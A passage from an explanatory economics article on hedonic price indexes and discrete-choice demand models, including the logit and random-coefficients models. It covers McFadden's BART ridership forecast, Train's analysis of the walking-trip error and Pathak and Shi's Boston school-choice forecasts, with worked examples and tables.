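where D is the number of units sold and |∂D/∂p| is the number of sales the firm would lose by raising its price a dollar. The second term is the markup. A hedonic regression estimates the average cost plus the average markup of products with given characteristics.

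For example, suppose a fast laptop costs $600 to make. The firm sells 1,000 and would lose five sales for each dollar it added to the price, so its markup is $200 and its price is $800. An ordinary laptop sells for $500, so the hedonic price of speed is $300. A rival then launches an equally fast laptop. If the first firm still sells 1,000 but would now lose ten sales for each added dollar, its markup falls to $100. The hedonic price of speed falls to $200, even though neither the cost of making a fast laptop nor buyers' preferences for speed have changed.

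Pakes found this kind of instability in data on personal computers from 1995 to 1999. The coefficients on speed changed sign between years, and statistical tests rejected almost every version of the hypothesis that the coefficients were constant. The largest break came in the year when the Pentium II chip spread through the market. Pakes concluded that the coefficients have no obvious interpretation in terms of tastes or costs, and that the theory does not require a desirable characteristic to have a positive coefficient.

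Triplett argued that weak competition among sellers does not affect what we can infer about buyers from prices. However sellers arrived at the price curve, a buyer who cannot influence prices still chooses the point where its slope equals the value they place on a little more of the characteristic. This holds if there are enough products to form a curve, but Pakes points out that development costs prevent firms from filling every gap between products. Suppose shops sold only a ten-hour laptop at $400 and a 20-hour one at $1,000. If Ann bought the ten-hour laptop, we could infer that she values the extra ten hours at no more than $600, but there would be no slope from which to infer her value for a little more battery life.

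### How do statistical agencies use hedonic prices?

The more modest aim of a price index is to measure how much prices changed for goods of constant quality. Traditionally, a data collector returns to the same shop, finds the same good and records its new price. This "matched-model" method cannot use goods that have disappeared, which tend to be those that newer products have made obsolete and whose market value has fallen most. In Pakes's data, only 8 to 23 percent of computers were still on the market a year later. Matched-model indexes showed almost no change in computer prices, whereas hedonic indexes showed them falling by 15 to 19 percent a year.

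When a good disappears, the hedonic method estimates its missing price from its characteristics. Suppose laptop D is no longer sold, and a regression on this year's laptops gives a price of $656 for its characteristics, compared with $820 from last year's regression. The index then records a fall of 20 percent. If such a laptop were still on sale at $656, someone who bought D last year could have $164 less this year, buy it again, and have as much left for everything else. They might do even better by choosing something new. The hedonic price change is therefore an upper limit on the compensation that buyers need, and calculating it requires no estimate of their preferences. When the old good is no longer on sale, Pakes's proof needs further conditions, such as the availability of a good that is at least as valuable to every buyer.

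The limit may be far from the true figure. Pakes warns that a hedonic index omits the gains of people who value a new product at much more than its price, such as buyers who value a laptop's portability at far more than its extra cost over a desktop. Measuring those gains requires a model of preferences.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics began making hedonic adjustments for personal computers in 1998 and televisions in 1999. In 2000 it extended them to goods including refrigerators, washing machines and college textbooks. Researchers continue to apply the method to new markets. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) sets out a hedonic index for AI services, with capability as the characteristic, and calculates how much of the fall in price a matched index misses.

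A characteristic with no price history is harder to handle. Suppose this year's laptops have fingerprint readers and last year's had none. Last year's formula has no price for a reader, so it cannot give the price that a new laptop would have had last year. This year's formula can price a laptop without a reader, but the resulting index covers only last year's laptops and leaves out whatever buyers gain from the readers. Using the earlier period's formula leaves new characteristics unpriced, but Pakes found that an index based on it suited monthly deadlines, because an agency does not have to estimate a new formula first.

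Agencies can also bring in a new good without valuing its characteristics, through a procedure Pakes calls linking. The agency assumes either that the new good's quality-adjusted price is the same as the price of the good it replaces, or that it changed in line with the prices of goods on sale in both periods. It attributes the rest of the price difference to quality. Once goods with a new characteristic have been on sale, a regression can estimate the characteristic's price. In the computer data, the coefficients on new characteristics started out large and shrank as the characteristics became standard, so an estimate from the first months would have been too high for later years.

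### How accurately can economists impute prices?

Researchers can test imputation by hiding the prices of some products, fitting a formula to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden prices. They usually report R², the share of the variation in prices that the predictions account for. Bajari and colleagues ran this test on clothing that Amazon sold between 2013 and 2018, hiding the prices of about 2.6 million products. They used neural networks to turn each product's description and photograph into a long list of numbers, which served as its characteristics.

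| Method | Information about each product | R² for hidden products |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | category and subcategory | 30–45% |
| Linear regression | text and images | 55–65% |
| Decision trees | text and images | 70–80% |
| Neural network, each month separately | text and images | 75–85% |
| Neural network, all months together | text and images | 80–90% |

Better information and a more flexible formula each added roughly 25 percentage points. Almost all the gain from better information came from the text descriptions, and photographs added very little beyond them. Individual errors could still be large. The network predicted a price of about $300 for a designer dress that was last priced at about $2,400, though the dress's average price over time was $464.

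Only about 3 percent of the hidden products were another size, colour or version of a product in the training data, and removing these lowered R² by about 0.001. But the network had seen the prices of other clothes in the same months, so the test did not measure how well it would predict the following year's prices. The best network has to be retrained when new months arrive, and its accuracy declined over the period as the range of products grew. The descriptions also included brand names, so a garment from an unknown brand would be a harder test.

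Despite these gains in accuracy, Bajari and colleagues found that linear regression led to similar conclusions about inflation, probably because errors on individual products average out. How often they compounded the price changes mattered much more. With yearly comparisons, their index fell by 0.98 percent a year, fairly close to the official figure of 0.31 percent. With monthly comparisons, the same predicted prices gave a fall of 5.27 percent a year, which they considered implausible.

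The advantage of machine learning also depends on how characteristics combine. Zeng (2021), in *Hedonic Imputation with Tree-based Decision Approaches*, compared linear regression with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. On simulated prices, random forests reached an R² of 0.97 and linear regression 0.87, but Zeng had generated those prices from a curved formula. When the simulated characteristics could easily replace one another, linear regression did slightly better. On real supermarket prices for frozen juice, the gap narrowed to 0.79 against 0.76. Zeng tested the models on hidden price records rather than hidden products, so they could have learned from the same juice in another week.

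Results for housing are similarly mixed. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) reviews one comparison in which a random forest was substantially more accurate than a hedonic regression, and another, on rents in Tanzania, Uganda and Malawi, in which the gains from machine learning were consistent but modest. *Fairness Drift* (2026) gave a hedonic regression and a machine-learning model the same twenty or so inputs and tested both on the same home sales. Which one was more accurate changed between years, though the data and the prediction task also changed in the final year. Some published accuracy figures also benefit from a price that a person has already set, which would not be available for a product that nobody has priced. *GenZ* points out that Zestimate, an online estimate of house values, is much more accurate for homes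 on the market because it can use the agent's listing price.

A hedonic regression can predict a good's total price accurately but estimate the contribution of each characteristic poorly. The most expensive computers in Pakes's data tended to be better in every respect, so the regressions could not reliably separate the price of speed from the price of memory. The coefficients changed when Pakes added more characteristics, but the price indexes hardly did. Methods for estimating the effect of one characteristic therefore need separate tests. *Recovering Direct Price Effects of Environmental Amenities in Housing Markets* (2026) simulated house sales in which the true effect of a local amenity was known. A machine-learning method recovered that effect about as well as the best conventional one, and its relative performance improved with larger samples.

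Even a perfectly estimated price effect would give only the $40 that Ann would pay for an eleventh hour. The firm planning the laptop knows that the market price for such a machine is about $710. If it is considering charging $600, it needs to know how many people would switch to it from laptops A through D, which depends on parts of their bid curves that no purchase has revealed. In Rosen's theory, a change in one product's price also changes the choices of buyers and sellers of other products, so a successful launch would alter the price curve that the firm used for its forecast. To predict sales, economists therefore use demand models that estimate tastes from the products people choose.

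## How is demand for an unsold product calculated?

The firm planning the laptop with 12 gigabytes of memory and nine hours of battery life wants to know how many people would buy it at $600. Most modern forecasts of this kind build on a model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974. In McFadden's model, as in Rosen's, each buyer picks one option and cannot mix several.

### The logit model

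McFadden split the utility that a person gets from an option into two parts. The first is a score, v, which depends on the option's characteristics and is the same for everyone in a given group. The second is a product-specific taste, the part of a person's liking for an option that its characteristics don't explain. Psychologists had used similar formulas since the 1920s, but they regarded choice itself as random. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), McFadden assumed instead that each person chooses the best option, and that the randomness reflects what the researcher doesn't know about that person. The model therefore still treats preferences as stable.

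If the product-specific tastes are independent draws from a certain lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option j is

P(j) = exp(vⱼ) ÷ [exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(vₙ)]

where n is the number of options and exp(v) is 2.718… raised to the power v. This is the logit model. An option whose score is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

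A forecast has three steps. The economist first estimates how much each characteristic adds to the score, using the options already on sale. Suppose laptops A, B, C and D have market shares of 22.5, 27.5, 27.5 and 22.5 percent. In the logit model, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals the difference between their scores. If m is the weight on a gigabyte, h the weight on an hour of battery life and c the weight on a dollar of price, comparing B, C and D with A gives

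8m − 140c = ln(27.5 ÷ 22.5) = 0.2
4h − 100c = ln(27.5 ÷ 22.5) = 0.2
8m + 4h − 280c = ln(22.5 ÷ 22.5) = 0

The solution is m = 0.2, h = 0.3 and c = 0.01. Buyers therefore value a gigabyte at 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = $20 and an hour at 0.3 ÷ 0.01 = $30. In this invented market, these values happen to equal the hedonic prices. Real data rarely fit exactly, so researchers look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the logit form makes this search easy for a computer.

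The economist then enters the new laptop's characteristics and price, which give a score of 2.4 + 2.7 − 6 = −0.9, and recalculates all the shares:

| Laptop | Score | exp(score) | Share before launch | Share after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.1 | 0.122 | 22.5% | 12.9% |
| B | −1.9 | 0.150 | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| C | −1.9 | 0.150 | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| D | −2.1 | 0.122 | 22.5% | 12.9% |
| New laptop | −0.9 | 0.407 | – | 42.8% |

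At $710, the price from the hedonic formula, the new laptop's share would be only 19.9 percent. The calculation uses no sales data for the new laptop. *Multinomial Logit and Conditional Logit*, from the software company SAS, describes this use of the model, which can predict the choice of a previously unavailable option from the weights and the option's characteristics.

Applied models usually add the option of buying nothing, since a launch may bring in new customers. The economist must then decide how many potential customers there are. *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand* (Nevo, 2000) describes work on breakfast cereal that assumed a market of one serving per person per day.

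The forecast also requires the old weights to apply to the new option. McFadden distinguishes generic valuations, which give a characteristic the same weight wherever it occurs, from valuations specific to an option. If a minute on a bus and a minute in a car have different weights, the weight of a minute on a train may differ from both. McFadden gave the method a hard test by forecasting the use of San Francisco's new rail system before it opened, as recalled in ACCESS Magazine.

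### The red bus and the blue bus

In the table, B outsells A by 27.5 to 22.5 before the launch and by the same ratio afterwards. This always happens in a logit model, because the odds between two options depend only on the scores of those two options. The property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives. The psychologist Duncan Luce took it as an axiom in 1959 and, as Rodríguez explains, derived the logit formula from it. A year later the economist Gerard Debreu objected that the formula gives too large a combined share to options that people regard as alike.

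The usual illustration, given by Betancourt (2026) in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, starts with commuters who either drive or take a blue bus. Suppose half do each, so the two options have equal scores. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except that it is red. It has the same score as the blue bus, so the logit model gives each of the three options a one-third share. But the red bus offers drivers nothing new, so half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each bus. With nine more buses in other colours, the model would predict that only one commuter in twelve drives.

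The error comes from the product-specific tastes. The model gives every commuter a new, independent liking for the red bus, so some drivers happen to like it enough to switch. But someone who dislikes the blue bus because the stop is far away will dislike the red one for the same reason. Betancourt notes that the logit prediction could be reasonable if the extra bus shortened waiting times or provided more seats, but it would then have changed the characteristics of the service.

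McFadden's version, which has a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, leads to a more general criticism. Any formula that reduces each option to one average score and ignores how similar the options are has the same kind of difficulty, so changing the bell curve does not help.

Economists kept using the logit model partly because this property makes forecasting easy. Independence keeps the odds between any two of the four old laptops unchanged, and the new laptop's score determines its odds against each of them. The forecaster only has to add 0.407 to the sum in the formula and scale down all the old shares by the same proportion. The property also reduces the data needed for estimation. McFadden shows in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* that if the property holds, a researcher can estimate the weights from each household's chosen home and a random sample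 of the other homes in the city.

Researchers can test whether independence holds before relying on it. In 1984, Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed estimating the weights twice, once with all the options and once with only some of them. If independence holds, the two sets of weights should not differ systematically.

If the test fails, one remedy is the nested logit model, which groups similar options and allows a person's tastes for options in the same group to be correlated. In McFadden's formula, a parameter from 0 to 1 measures the similarity of the options in a group. At 0, one third of the commuters drive, as in the ordinary model. At 0.5, about 41 percent drive. As the parameter approaches 1, the share approaches one half because the two buses count as a single option.

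The researcher has to choose how to group the products. Nevo observes that the boundaries between groups are often unclear, and that the order matters when there are several divisions. Dividing computers first by brand and then by technology gives different predictions from dividing them the other way round. A new product can also be hard to assign to a group. A forecaster in 1890 could have grouped the motor car with the horse for its flexibility or with the train for its speed.

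### Tastes that vary from person to person

A more flexible remedy is to let the weights on characteristics differ between people. Economists call these random coefficients. Suppose half the commuters like travelling by bus, which adds 4 points to a bus's score, and half dislike it, which subtracts 4. The logit formula applies within each half:

| Commuters | Drive before the red bus | Drive after the red bus |
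|---|---|---|
| Those who like buses | 2% | 1% |
| Those who dislike buses | 98% | 96% |
| Everyone | 50% | 49% |

The red bus now takes nearly all its passengers from the blue bus, because the people already riding the blue bus are the ones who like buses. Choices within each half of the population still satisfy independence from irrelevant alternatives, but the choices of the population as a whole do not. Nobody had to group the two buses, because their shared characteristic links them.

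McFadden already regarded varying tastes as the most promising remedy in 1976, but the calculations were impractical for more than about five options. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a workable method that avoided the independence property. The version that economists now use most for product markets comes from Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, a study of American car sales over twenty years. In a simplified form, consumer i's utility from product j is

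uᵢⱼ = Σₖ βᵢₖxⱼₖ − αpⱼ + ξⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- xⱼₖ is the amount of characteristic k in the product, and βᵢₖ is this consumer's weight on it.
- pⱼ is the price, and α is the weight on a dollar.
- ξⱼ is the product's unobserved quality, the part of its appeal that all buyers see and the researcher's list of characteristics omits.
- εᵢⱼ is the consumer's product-specific taste.

Each weight βᵢₖ equals an average plus a personal deviation, and the researcher estimates both the average and the typical size of the deviations. For cars, Berry and colleagues replaced the price term with one based on the logarithm of income left after the purchase, so that a price rise matters more to people with less money. They took the distribution of incomes from a government survey.

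They illustrate the effect of random coefficients with three cars. Suppose a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes have equal market shares, and the price of a BMW rises. The ordinary logit model predicts that equal numbers of BMW buyers will switch to each, because it treats these buyers as typical of the market except in their liking for the BMW. With random coefficients, BMW buyers tend to place a high weight on size, so more of them switch to the Mercedes. For the same reason, a new large car takes most of its customers from other large cars.

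Economists can estimate how much tastes vary without observing any individual purchases. Nevo describes three products, where A and B are similar and B and C have equal market shares. When the price of A rises, the ordinary logit model predicts equal gains for B and C. If B gains more, economists can use the difference to estimate how much people vary in their taste for the characteristics A and B share. Earlier product launches also help, because they show which existing products lost customers.

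No simple formula gives the market shares when weights vary in this way, so Berry and colleagues simulate consumers. A computer draws a set of weights for each simulated person, calculates that person's choice probabilities and averages them across all the simulated people. To forecast a launch, the economist adds the new product to the options and repeats the calculation.

### Quality that is not on the list

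Two products can have the same listed characteristics and price but very different sales. Suppose the market in the first table also contains laptop F, which matches A in memory, battery life and price but sells twice as many units. Without an extra term, the logit formula would give the two laptops equal shares. To fit the sales, F's score must be ln 2, or 0.69, higher than A's. This difference is F's advantage in unobserved quality, and at a weight of 0.01 per dollar, it is worth $69 to buyers.

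Economists calculate each product's unobserved quality by choosing the values that make the predicted market shares match the actual ones. For cars, according to Berry and colleagues, unobserved quality covers style, prestige, reputation and past experience, as well as measurable characteristics missing from the data. Without it, chance would be the model's only explanation for gaps between predicted and actual shares. Chance produces only tiny gaps in national sales data, so the model would fail almost any statistical test.

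Omitting unobserved quality also distorts the weight on price. Sellers know which products are stylish and charge more for them. If stylish cars are expensive and still sell well, a researcher whose data leave out style may conclude that buyers hardly care about price. The forecast for the new laptop would then understate how much demand falls when the price rises from $600 to $710.

To correct for this, Berry and colleagues use differences in price that come from competition. A car with many close rivals tends to have a lower markup, whatever its style, so the characteristics of rival cars help explain its price. The correction assumes that unobserved quality is unrelated to the listed characteristics, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It would fail if makers of powerful cars also spent more on design.

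### Removing the product-specific taste

The model still contains the product-specific taste term that caused the problem in the bus example. Random coefficients reduced the error, but about 1 percent of commuters in the example still stopped driving because of the color of a bus. *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model* (Berry and Pakes, 2007) describes a product-specific taste as a preference for a characteristic that only one product has. On that interpretation, every new product adds a characteristic to the list. Ladd's unique characteristics had the same effect on Lancaster's model.

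In a market with product-specific tastes, some people will like the next laptop enough to pay extra for it, however many are already on sale and even if it copies an existing model. Sellers therefore always keep a markup and always have a reason to launch another product. Each person's utility also grows without limit as firms add products, whatever those products are like. Berry and Pakes warn that this can make estimates of the gains from new products unreliable.

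The pure characteristics model of Berry and Pakes omits the term:

uᵢⱼ = Σₖ βᵢₖxⱼₖ − αᵢpⱼ + ξⱼ

People now differ only in their weights on characteristics and price, and these weights determine each person's choice, apart from ties. This makes the model the closest of these to Lancaster's, though consumers still buy one product instead of a mixture, and the researcher cannot see one of the characteristics, ξ. The model assumes that everyone wants more of ξ.

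In the simplest case, everyone agrees on quality and people differ only in how much they mind paying. Suppose a laptop of quality 4 costs $400 and one of quality 7 costs $1,000. Price sensitivity, measured in points of quality per $100, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People below 0.5 buy the better laptop and the rest buy the cheaper one. A firm then launches a laptop of quality 5:

| Price of the new laptop | Share of the $400 laptop | Share of the new laptop | Share of the $1,000 laptop |
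|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| $550 | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| $600 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The new laptop loses all its customers at $600, the price at which it lies on a straight line between its two neighbours. Lancaster's good C had a similar limit at $1.20, the cost of an equivalent mixture of A and B. A logit model has no such limit because it gives every product some buyers at any price.

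Berry and Pakes tested how much the extra term matters by simulating markets without product-specific tastes, each with about 100 products. One product had such a close substitute that it would have lost all its customers if its price had risen 1 percent. The usual model, estimated from the same data, predicted a loss of 3.7 percent. When they kept that model's estimates of how much tastes vary but recalculated everything else without the extra term, the predicted loss was the correct 100 percent. They built these markets to fit the pure characteristics model, so the result cannot show which model suits real buyers.

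Neither assumption is entirely believable. In the pure characteristics model, nobody would ride a red bus that cost a cent more than an identical blue one, though some passengers surely prefer red. Berry and Pakes point out that if this model had a separate unobserved characteristic for each product, it would include the usual model as a special case. They regard the two as opposite extremes and hope that the truth lies between them. The usual model is easier to compute and never predicts zero sales for a product that people are buying.

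### What must the forecaster supply?

To predict demand for a product with no sales, these models need its characteristics, its unobserved quality and each consumer's product-specific taste. The forecaster can measure only the characteristics in advance. The firm can measure the laptop's memory and battery life on a prototype, and it sets the price itself, though Berry and Pakes note that a forecast also needs an assumption about rivals' prices.

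Economists infer unobserved quality from the difference between predicted and actual sales, so they cannot calculate it before a product's launch. The firm might assume that the new laptop will match the average of the others or share the reputation of the firm's previous model. The forecast of 42.8 percent in the first table assumed that the new laptop had no advantage or disadvantage in unobserved quality. If its unobserved quality were as far above the others' as laptop F's is above A's, its share would be 60 percent. If it were equally far below, its share would be 27 percent.

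The forecaster cannot know each person's product-specific tastes either, but a forecast of total sales needs only their overall pattern. The logit model assumes that these tastes vary as much for the new laptop as for the old ones and are unrelated to tastes for the old ones, while the pure characteristics model assumes that people have no product-specific tastes. If the new laptop is nearly a copy of B, the logit model makes the same mistake as in the red bus example. If it has an unusual design that some people love and others hate, the pure characteristics model leaves out the tastes that will decide who buys it.

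## Have these models predicted demand for new options?

The best-known test of the logit model began while the San Francisco area was building a new railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls looking for a natural experiment to show whether the method could forecast demand for an entirely new way of travelling. BART offered one because researchers could survey commuters before it opened.

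Planners at that time relied on gravity models. These divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with the number of people or jobs in each and falls with the time the trip takes, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. A gravity model treats everyone in a zone alike, so it ignores whether a particular commuter owns a car or lives near a station. McFadden also thought it was very hard to use such a model to get a relevant answer about a new railway. The official 1973 forecast, based loosely on such calculations, was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden attributes that figure partly to enthusiasm for the project. According to ACCESS Magazine, BART initially forecast 258,500 riders for 1975 but had 131,400.

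McFadden's team instead estimated how individual commuters weighed cost, travel time and walking, using journeys they made before the opening. The researchers interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, a Spanish edition of the Nobel lecture, compares the predictions with the choices of 631 people:

| Journey to work | Predicted share | Standard error (percentage points) | Actual share |
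|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 11.4 | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 10.7 | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 3.7 | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 2.5 | 6.2% |

The forecast for BART had a standard error of 2.5 points, which implies a range of about 1 to 11 percent. McFadden admits the team was lucky to come so close to the actual result, but the range still excluded the official forecast of 15 percent.

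The lecture also compares the predictions with each person's later choice. The 39 people who took BART had an average predicted probability of 29 percent of doing so, compared with 4 percent for the 378 who drove alone. The model therefore had some success in identifying who would take the train, as well as how many people would.

In the 2002 article, McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport, and so underrated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. They had also predicted too many bus passengers.

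### How many people walked to BART?

The error about walking was much larger than McFadden's table suggests. Kenneth Train, a member of the same research group, described it in a conference paper, *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). He fitted a logit model to 771 people who worked in the Bay Area before BART opened. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one.

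The model's weights measure how much these commuters disliked different parts of a journey. A minute of walking lowered an option's score by 0.0689 points and a minute on the bus lowered it by 0.0259, so walking was about 2.7 times as unpleasant per minute. Waiting, changing buses and spending money also lowered the score. Each option also had a constant, a fixed number of points for everything the list of characteristics left out, such as comfort or the risk of crime. Researchers can estimate this constant, like unobserved quality, only from observed choices.

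BART added three options, since people could reach a station on foot, by bus or by car. Train could calculate their travel times and costs but not their constants, because nobody had yet chosen BART. Train therefore used the bus constants, in effect assuming that BART differed from a bus only in its timetable, route and fare. BART reached by car received the constant for a bus reached by car, and the other two BART options received the constant for a bus reached on foot.

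| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.19% | 59.53% |
| Carpool | 20.95% | 21.57% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.37% | 10.71% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.20% | 1.42% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.53% | 0.63% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.82% | 0.94% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.94% | 5.20% |

The forecast for walking to BART was twelve times too high, and only four people in the sample did it. The predicted share for all public transport was 25.9 percent, and the actual share was 18.9 percent. That seven-point excess almost exactly matched the excess for walking to BART, because the smaller errors for the other four kinds of public transport nearly cancelled out.

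Together, the three BART options had a predicted share of 12.3 percent and an actual share of 6.8 percent, while McFadden's figures were 6.3 and 6.2 percent. In his paper, Train also recalculated the shares to see how well the model worked apart from its worst error. He removed BART on foot from everyone's options and left out the four people who had chosen it. The two remaining BART options then add up to 6.3 percent predicted and 6.2 percent actual, the same as McFadden's figures. The other shares also match McFadden's table, as does the remaining sample of 631 people. McFadden's published comparison is therefore almost certainly this recalculated one, although neither the lecture's account of BART nor the 2002 article mentions the removal.

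The famous forecast of 6.3 percent was for BART's share among people who do not walk to it. Nobody knew before the opening that walkers should be left out, so the result does not show that the model could predict BART's total share in advance. The model's forecast for the whole railway was 82 percent too high. BART's own ridership forecast was 97 percent too high, though it covered all riders rather than only a sample of commuters. The characteristics model was not much more accurate than the official method at predicting the total, which planners most needed to know.

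The model was better at predicting choices that resembled what people had done before. After Train removed walkers, it forecast a 5.29 percent share for driving to a BART station, and the actual share was 5.23 percent. Commuters who already drove to a bus had provided some evidence about such trips. This match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast for the whole system would be, because Train chose which option to remove after seeing the results.

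### Why did the forecast fail for walkers?

Train considered three explanations: a failure of independence from irrelevant alternatives, non-generic characteristics of BART, and faulty data on walking times.

If commuters regard the forms of public transport as close substitutes, the ordinary logit model predicts too many passengers, just as it does for the red and blue buses. Train tested this with two models in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and using public transport, and then pick a form of public transport. In one model, the value of public transport depended only on the form the person was most likely to use, so a near-copy of an existing bus would attract almost nobody new. In the other, called the log-sum model, it depended on a formula combining all the available forms.

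The ordinary model overpredicted public transport use by 37 percent, the first alternative by 35 percent, and the log-sum model by 22 percent. Train concluded that failure of independence was not a primary cause of the error but might have contributed. The log-sum model removed about two fifths of the excess, which suggests that the contribution was not negligible. But grouping similar options cannot fully correct a forecast that scores one of them far too high.

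The explanation that matters most for new goods is that BART had non-generic characteristics. Train uses this term for an important characteristic that no earlier option had, or for one that earlier options shared but that people value differently in the new option. In either case, choices made before the launch cannot reveal the characteristic's value in the new option.

Train estimated new models from choices made after the opening to test whether people valued familiar characteristics differently on BART than on buses. A minute on a comfortable train might be less unpleasant than a minute on a bus. Waiting for a train or changing between trains might bother people less because they can usually do it indoors. Walking to BART might be worse than walking to a bus stop because many stations stood among car parks. Train tested all four possibilities and found no statistically significant difference.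 But the tests could have missed a real difference because the sample contained only 43 BART passengers, including the four walkers.

Train then looked for characteristics missing from the list. If walking to BART had the same unlisted advantages and drawbacks as walking to a bus, its constant should have been close to zero, the value borrowed for the forecast. But the constant estimated from choices after BART opened was significantly below zero, so something other than measured time and cost put people off walking to BART.

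A rough calculation that treats all commuters as alike suggests the missing drawback lowered the option's score by about 2.6 points, enough to reduce its share from 7.53 to 0.63 percent. At Train's weight on walking, that equals about 37 extra minutes on foot in each day's round trip. The constant shows that something was missing but does not identify it. It could reflect the surroundings of the stations, a fear of crime or an error in the data, and a forecaster would need to know which before applying the lesson to another railway.

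The remaining explanation is an error in the data on walking times. The researchers calculated how far each person lived from a bus stop using two computer simulations of the transport network. One represented 1965, and the other represented the network that planners expected in 1980, which included many new bus lines. To represent 1975, the researchers removed the lines that did not yet exist from the 1980 simulation but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. As a result, the average walk to a bus appeared to be 1.78 times as long before BART opened as afterwards, although the bus system had hardly changed.

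Understating walking distances makes buses look too attractive. This is consistent with the errors that remained after Train removed the option of walking to BART. The model still predicted that 12.5 percent of people would walk to a bus, compared with an actual 10.8 percent, and that too few would drive alone. Its predictions for driving to a BART station were nearly right, as one would expect, because planners knew fairly accurately where the stations would be. Train regarded the conclusions as tentative and planned to repeat the tests with distances calculated by hand.

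More careful preparation of the data would have prevented the error in walking times, but it would not have revealed a drawback that no bus or car journey had. McFadden now thinks that asking people what they would do in well-constructed hypothetical situations leads to much better forecasts for innovative products. Such a survey might have shown that people would not walk to BART, which could not be learned from records of their earlier journeys.

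### Other forecasts and their outcomes

Later railways provide little further evidence about these models. ACCESS Magazine reports that few passenger forecasts for new systems in other American cities came close to the actual numbers. McFadden's models had been published by then, but the forecasters may not have used them. The magazine suggests that both the methods and the reasons behind such optimistic forecasts deserve scrutiny. One possible reason is that cities that wanted a railway preferred high forecasts to accurate ones.

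Pathak and Shi (2017) point out in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* that economists seldom check this kind of model against later events. They quote the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who complain that researchers who study markets seem to favour simulations "as a matter of principle", without showing that the simulations predict accurately.

The few checks that Pathak and Shi list had mixed results. A 2006 study by Peters found that simulations of airline mergers did not accurately predict ticket prices afterward. Misra and Nair used a model to help design a pay scheme for a sales force, and reported in 2011 that the scheme produced the outcomes the model predicted. Neither study tests whether tastes carry over to a new product. The mergers changed who owned existing airlines, and price forecasts depend on how airlines behave as well as on what passengers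 want. The pay scheme changed what employees earned.

Researchers more often test a model on hidden data, as Bajari and colleagues did with clothing prices. Pathak and Shi consider this a weaker test than a published forecast, because a researcher can try several models and report only the one that fits. Even researchers who never look at the hidden data may have heard roughly what happened and chosen their model accordingly. To avoid both problems, Pathak and Shi published their methods and forecasts for Boston's school choice reform before families chose schools under the new rules. They believe nobody since the BART study had done this and then checked the results.

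### Forecasting school choices in Boston

Boston asks families to list public schools in order of preference. Each child first applies to the family's top choice. Each school programme provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who apply to the next programme on their lists. This continues until no applications are left. Families cannot improve their chances by hiding their real favourite, so the lists are unusually good evidence of what they want. The lists also show how families rank the schools, whereas a purchase shows only the buyer's first choice.

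Until 2013 the city had three large zones, and families could apply to any school in their own zone, any school within a mile, and a few schools that were open to the whole city. From 2014, each family received a list based on its address. The list included every school within a mile and the nearest schools that the city rated highly. The reform affected two entry grades, K1 and K2. The average K1 applicant gained access to 2.5 schools, lost access to 16.1 and kept 9.4.

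The options were therefore only mildly new. Some Boston families could apply for the first time to a school that other families had been choosing for years.

Pathak and Shi used a logit model and a version with random coefficients. The characteristics included the walking distance to the school, whether a sibling already went there, the pupils' mathematics results, and whether the programme suited a child learning English. The weights on some characteristics depended on the family's race and the typical income in its neighbourhood.

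The researchers compared these models with a simple rule that required no estimation. The rule assumes that children already at a school want to stay in their programme or, failing that, at the school. Families then prefer schools attended by a brother or sister and, for children learning English, suitable language programmes. They rank the remaining schools by official rating, preferring the shorter walk when ratings are equal. City staff and parents had told the researchers that many people expected families to choose roughly this way.

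Pathak and Shi forecast three outcomes for each of 14 neighbourhoods: the chance that a child who wanted a place at a highly rated school would get one, the average distance to school, and the number of children left without a place. The table gives the combined error across neighbourhoods, so lower numbers are better. The last two columns show the forecasts redone with the children who actually applied in 2014, but without their choices.

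| Outcome and grade | Simple rule, as forecast | Logit, as forecast | Simple rule, actual applicants | Logit, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a highly rated school, K1 (percentage points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Chance of a highly rated school, K2 (percentage points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
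| Children without a place, K1 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Children without a place, K2 | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

In the original forecasts, the logit model was clearly more accurate than the simple rule for K1. For K2, the rule was more accurate on two of the three outcomes. When Pathak and Shi used the actual applicants, the logit model was more accurate in all six comparisons, though its advantage in predicting children without places was tiny.

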